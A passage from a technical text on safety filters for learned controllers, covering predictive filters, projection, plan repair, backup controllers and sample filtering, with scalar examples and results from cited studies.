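| 0 | 4.75 | −0.75, −0.84 (accepted proposal) | 5.10, inside the estimate |
| 1 | 4.95 | −0.84, −1 (stored plan) | 5.12, outside |
| 2 | 5.10 | −1, −1 (stored plan) | 5.14, outside |
| 24 | 10.52 | | Limit already broken |

With the correct set, |x| ≤ 5, the check would have rejected the proposal at step 0. Checking the stored plan too would have revealed the error at step 1, when full braking could still take the state from 4.95 to 4.94. This extra check takes at most one more simulation per step and can detect a bad terminal set or a model error early. It does not repair either one, and the controller still needs another safe input to apply.

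### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter can adjust a proposed input, not just accept or reject it. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 scheme for linear systems searches at each step for a feasible plan whose first input is as close as possible to the proposed one. If the proposed input can begin a feasible plan, the filter applies it unchanged. The proposed input can come from any source, including a human driver.

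Suppose the scalar system is at 4.9 and a controller proposes an input of 0.5. The filter applies −0.88, which moves the state to 5, the edge of the safe set. A stored plan based on u = −0.2x would apply −0.98 and hold the state at 4.9. The filter changes the proposed input less but leaves no room for model error, so it needs constraint tightening more than the stored plan does.

Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a mass on a spring whose model parameters were wrong by 20%. They estimated the necessary margin from 600 measurements and report that it holds with probability 0.97. Without the filter, the test signal pushed the system past a limit within the first few steps. The filter kept the system within its limits and changed the signal only near the edge of the safe set. They could also enlarge the terminal set during operation by adding states from earlier feasible plans and their convex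 hull, which is valid here because the planning problem is convex.

For nonlinear systems, the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a model learned from data and aims to keep the system safe at all times with a chosen probability. It tightens the limits to allow for the growing uncertainty along each plan. If it finds no plan over the full horizon, it tries again with a horizon that ends when the last successful plan would have reached the terminal set. If the model is exact, the rest of that plan guarantees that this second attempt has a solution. The filter must solve a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step, and Hose and colleagues point out that the computing time has no worst-case bound.

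In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that predictive safety filters, too, depend on the model and can fail when the system deviates even slightly from it. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and brings the state back to where the filter works. As with the barrier functions discussed earlier, this recovery requires spare control authority outside the safe set.

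### Projection onto safe inputs

If the engineer already has a control invariant set, the controller does not need a plan. It can replace the network's input with the nearest allowed input that keeps the next state in the set. In the scalar example with positive x, this means limiting the input to at most

5 − 1.2x

At x = 5, the network output of −0.99 that made failure unavoidable in an earlier example becomes −1. At x = 3, the formula gives 1.4, so every allowed input passes unchanged.

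For a linear system and a set with flat sides, the projection is a small quadratic programme. Wang and colleagues note that adding such a projection to a network guarantees recursive feasibility but not stability. For example, the projection would never change the output of a network that holds the scalar system at x = 3. The method also requires a correct invariant set, which is hard to find for most nonlinear systems.

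### Repairing an infeasible plan

Wang and colleagues' correction changes the whole plan and needs only a terminal set. It starts from the network's inputs u and their simulated states X(u). Let G describe how these states respond to small changes in the inputs. The computer then finds new inputs v and states s that minimise

‖s − X(u)‖² + ‖v − u‖²

subject to s = X(u) + G(v − u) and to all the limits on s and v. This is a quadratic programme, because the linear approximation replaces the nonlinear model. The computer simulates the new inputs with the true model and repeats the correction if they are still infeasible.

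For a linear system the approximation is exact, so one correction gives a feasible plan if there is one. For a nonlinear system, Wang and colleagues prove that the distance D to the nearest feasible plan shrinks quadratically:

D(next) ≤ K·D²

If K = 1 and D = 0.1, two corrections reduce D to 0.0001. The theorem holds only if the network's plan starts close enough to a feasible plan at which the active constraints are independent. It guarantees feasibility only as the number of corrections goes to infinity, so the plan may still violate the constraints slightly when the computer stops correcting it.

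The test of the correction used a model of two water tanks and 6,372 states for which a feasible plan exists. The network's plans were feasible at 38.56% of these states before the correction and at 99.92% after at most ten rounds. The largest violation fell from 2.45 to less than 0.00001. The average time with the correction was 1.33 milliseconds, compared with 0.04 for the network alone and 140 for full optimisation. However, Wang and colleagues had trained the network on these same states, so its plans may start farther from feasibility at new ones.

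Even a tiny remaining violation of the terminal constraint can matter, as with the oversized estimate |x| ≤ 5.1. Correcting the plan towards a slightly smaller terminal set would avoid this. The controller can also run Hose and colleagues' check on the corrected plan and use the stored plan if the correction fails.

### Backup controllers

Other filters use a backup controller, such as one that brakes a car to a standstill. The engineer proves only that a small base set is safe, for example the states close to standstill. The filter then simulates the backup controller from the current or next state to check whether the system reaches the base set without breaking a limit. All the states that pass this check form a larger safe set, which the engineer does not have to compute explicitly.

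In the scalar example, suppose the base set is |x| ≤ 1 and the backup controller brakes fully. The recoverable states are those with |x| up to 3.39 if the simulation covers 5 steps, 4.35 for 10 steps and 4.90 for 20. A backup controller that brakes with only half the available input could never recover a state with |x| above 2.5, however long the simulation.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three ways to use the backup simulation:

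- Backup control barrier functions use the smallest margin along the simulated run as a barrier function, and a quadratic programme finds the nearest input that satisfies the barrier condition.
- Model predictive shielding checks whether the backup could take over after one more step of the normal controller. If it could not, the backup takes over now.
- A method called gatekeeper looks for the longest time that the normal controller can run before the backup has to take over.

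All three can intervene when the normal controller would have been safe. Suppose a car approaches a bend too fast to stop before the outer wall but slowly enough to steer through the bend. Shielding with a braking backup takes over before the bend. Gatekeeper can also check whether the car can safely steer through the bend and then brake, so it may let the normal controller continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the normal controller's input wherever shielding does.

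#### Learning the backup

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup controller too. Their filter is the quadratic programme of the backup barrier method. In the first phase, a network learns to reach the base set quickly without breaking a limit. This network needs no separate proof, because the filter simulates it at every step and relies only on runs that succeed. In the second phase, another network learns the task by trial and error, with the filter already attached to its output.

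Yun and colleagues prove that this filter keeps any task network safe, however badly the network has learned. The theorem assumes an exact model without disturbances, a certified base set and a starting state from which the backup can recover. The controller must also update fast enough, and the filter must check enough points along the backup run.

Yun and colleagues tested it on two tasks whose reference paths were designed to leave the allowed region. A wheeled robot had to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side of a lane while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling half a metre below the top of the loop. They trained ten controllers with each method and ran each controller 1,000 times. The errors measure the typical distance from the reference path.

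| Method | Safe runs, robot | Error, robot | Safe runs, quadrotor | Error, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
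| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Lagrangian training | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The last two methods include the limits in training but have no filter when the controller runs. The first two rows differ only in the backup controller. For the quadrotor, learning the backup raised the share of recoverable test states from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling. The task network could therefore fly the quadrotor closer to the ceiling before the filter intervened. Yun and colleagues attribute the violations under shielding to rapid switching between controllers at the edge of the lane.

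The filtered controller took 0.34 milliseconds per step for the robot and 0.62 for the quadrotor. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task nearly tripled the number of constraints in the quadratic programme, but the time rose only to 0.82 milliseconds. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real machine or with an uncertain model.

### Filtering the samples as well as the output

A sampling planner can filter both its simulated paths and its final output. *DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) uses a Hamilton–Jacobi reachability value computed in advance. The filter leaves the input unchanged while the value is positive and applies the safest input when it reaches zero. The planner uses this filter at every step of every simulated path, so every sample stays within the limits and can help improve performance. It then filters the first input of the averaged plan,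 because an average of safe plans can still be unsafe.

In the first test, a simulated car drove at constant speed through a 10-metre square with 40 obstacles. The table shows the results of 100 runs per method. Runs that neither reached the goal nor collided ran out of time.

| Method | Goal, 1,000 samples | Collision, 1,000 samples | Goal, 60 samples | Collision, 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
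| Obstacle penalty only | 49% | 50% | 11% | 89% |
| Obstacle penalty and output filter | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Barrier penalty and repair step | 83% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| Both filters | 99% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. With both filters, it reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 65% to 68% for planners that filtered only the output. None of these planners caused a collision.

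On a real miniature car, the two planners without a filter left the track at a tight bend. Both filters together took 2.5 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.7 or 1.8 for the other methods, and the car needed a new input only every 20 milliseconds. In a shorter account of the work, Borquez and colleagues report that the car completed a lap in 15.06 seconds with both filters and in 16.21 to 16.54 seconds with the other methods that stayed on the track.

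The filter checks only the current state, so in the scalar example it would intervene too late. At 4.9 the value is still positive, so the filter would accept an input of +1, which takes the system to 6.88, where it cannot recover. But the miniature car travels at most 2.8 centimetres between updates, so a small safety margin can cover the delay. The method also needs a known model and a precomputed reachability value, which makes it hard to use where obstacles change quickly.

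### When frequent intervention harms performance

The number of interventions alone is a poor measure of harm. In Hose and colleagues' reactor, the stored plan replaced the controller's new plan on almost half of all steps, mostly because the stored plan scored better on the controller's own objective.

A filter designed only for safety can make performance worse. In Borquez and colleagues' car test, the planner with only an output filter ran out of time in 20% of runs, compared with 1% when its samples were filtered too. The output filter prevents a collision but does not help the planner find a way round the obstacle, so the planner may propose the same blocked route again at the next step. Filtering the samples lets the planner choose a route based on how the car will actually move.

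Yun and colleagues found a similar effect in training. They added a filter to a quadrotor controller that had learned the loop without one. The filtered controller was safe in all 1,000 runs, and further training with the filter attached reduced its errors in position, speed and orientation by 41% to 45%. But the improved network depended on the filter. When they removed it after training, the quadrotor exceeded the ceiling in every run, by an average of 0.49 metres.
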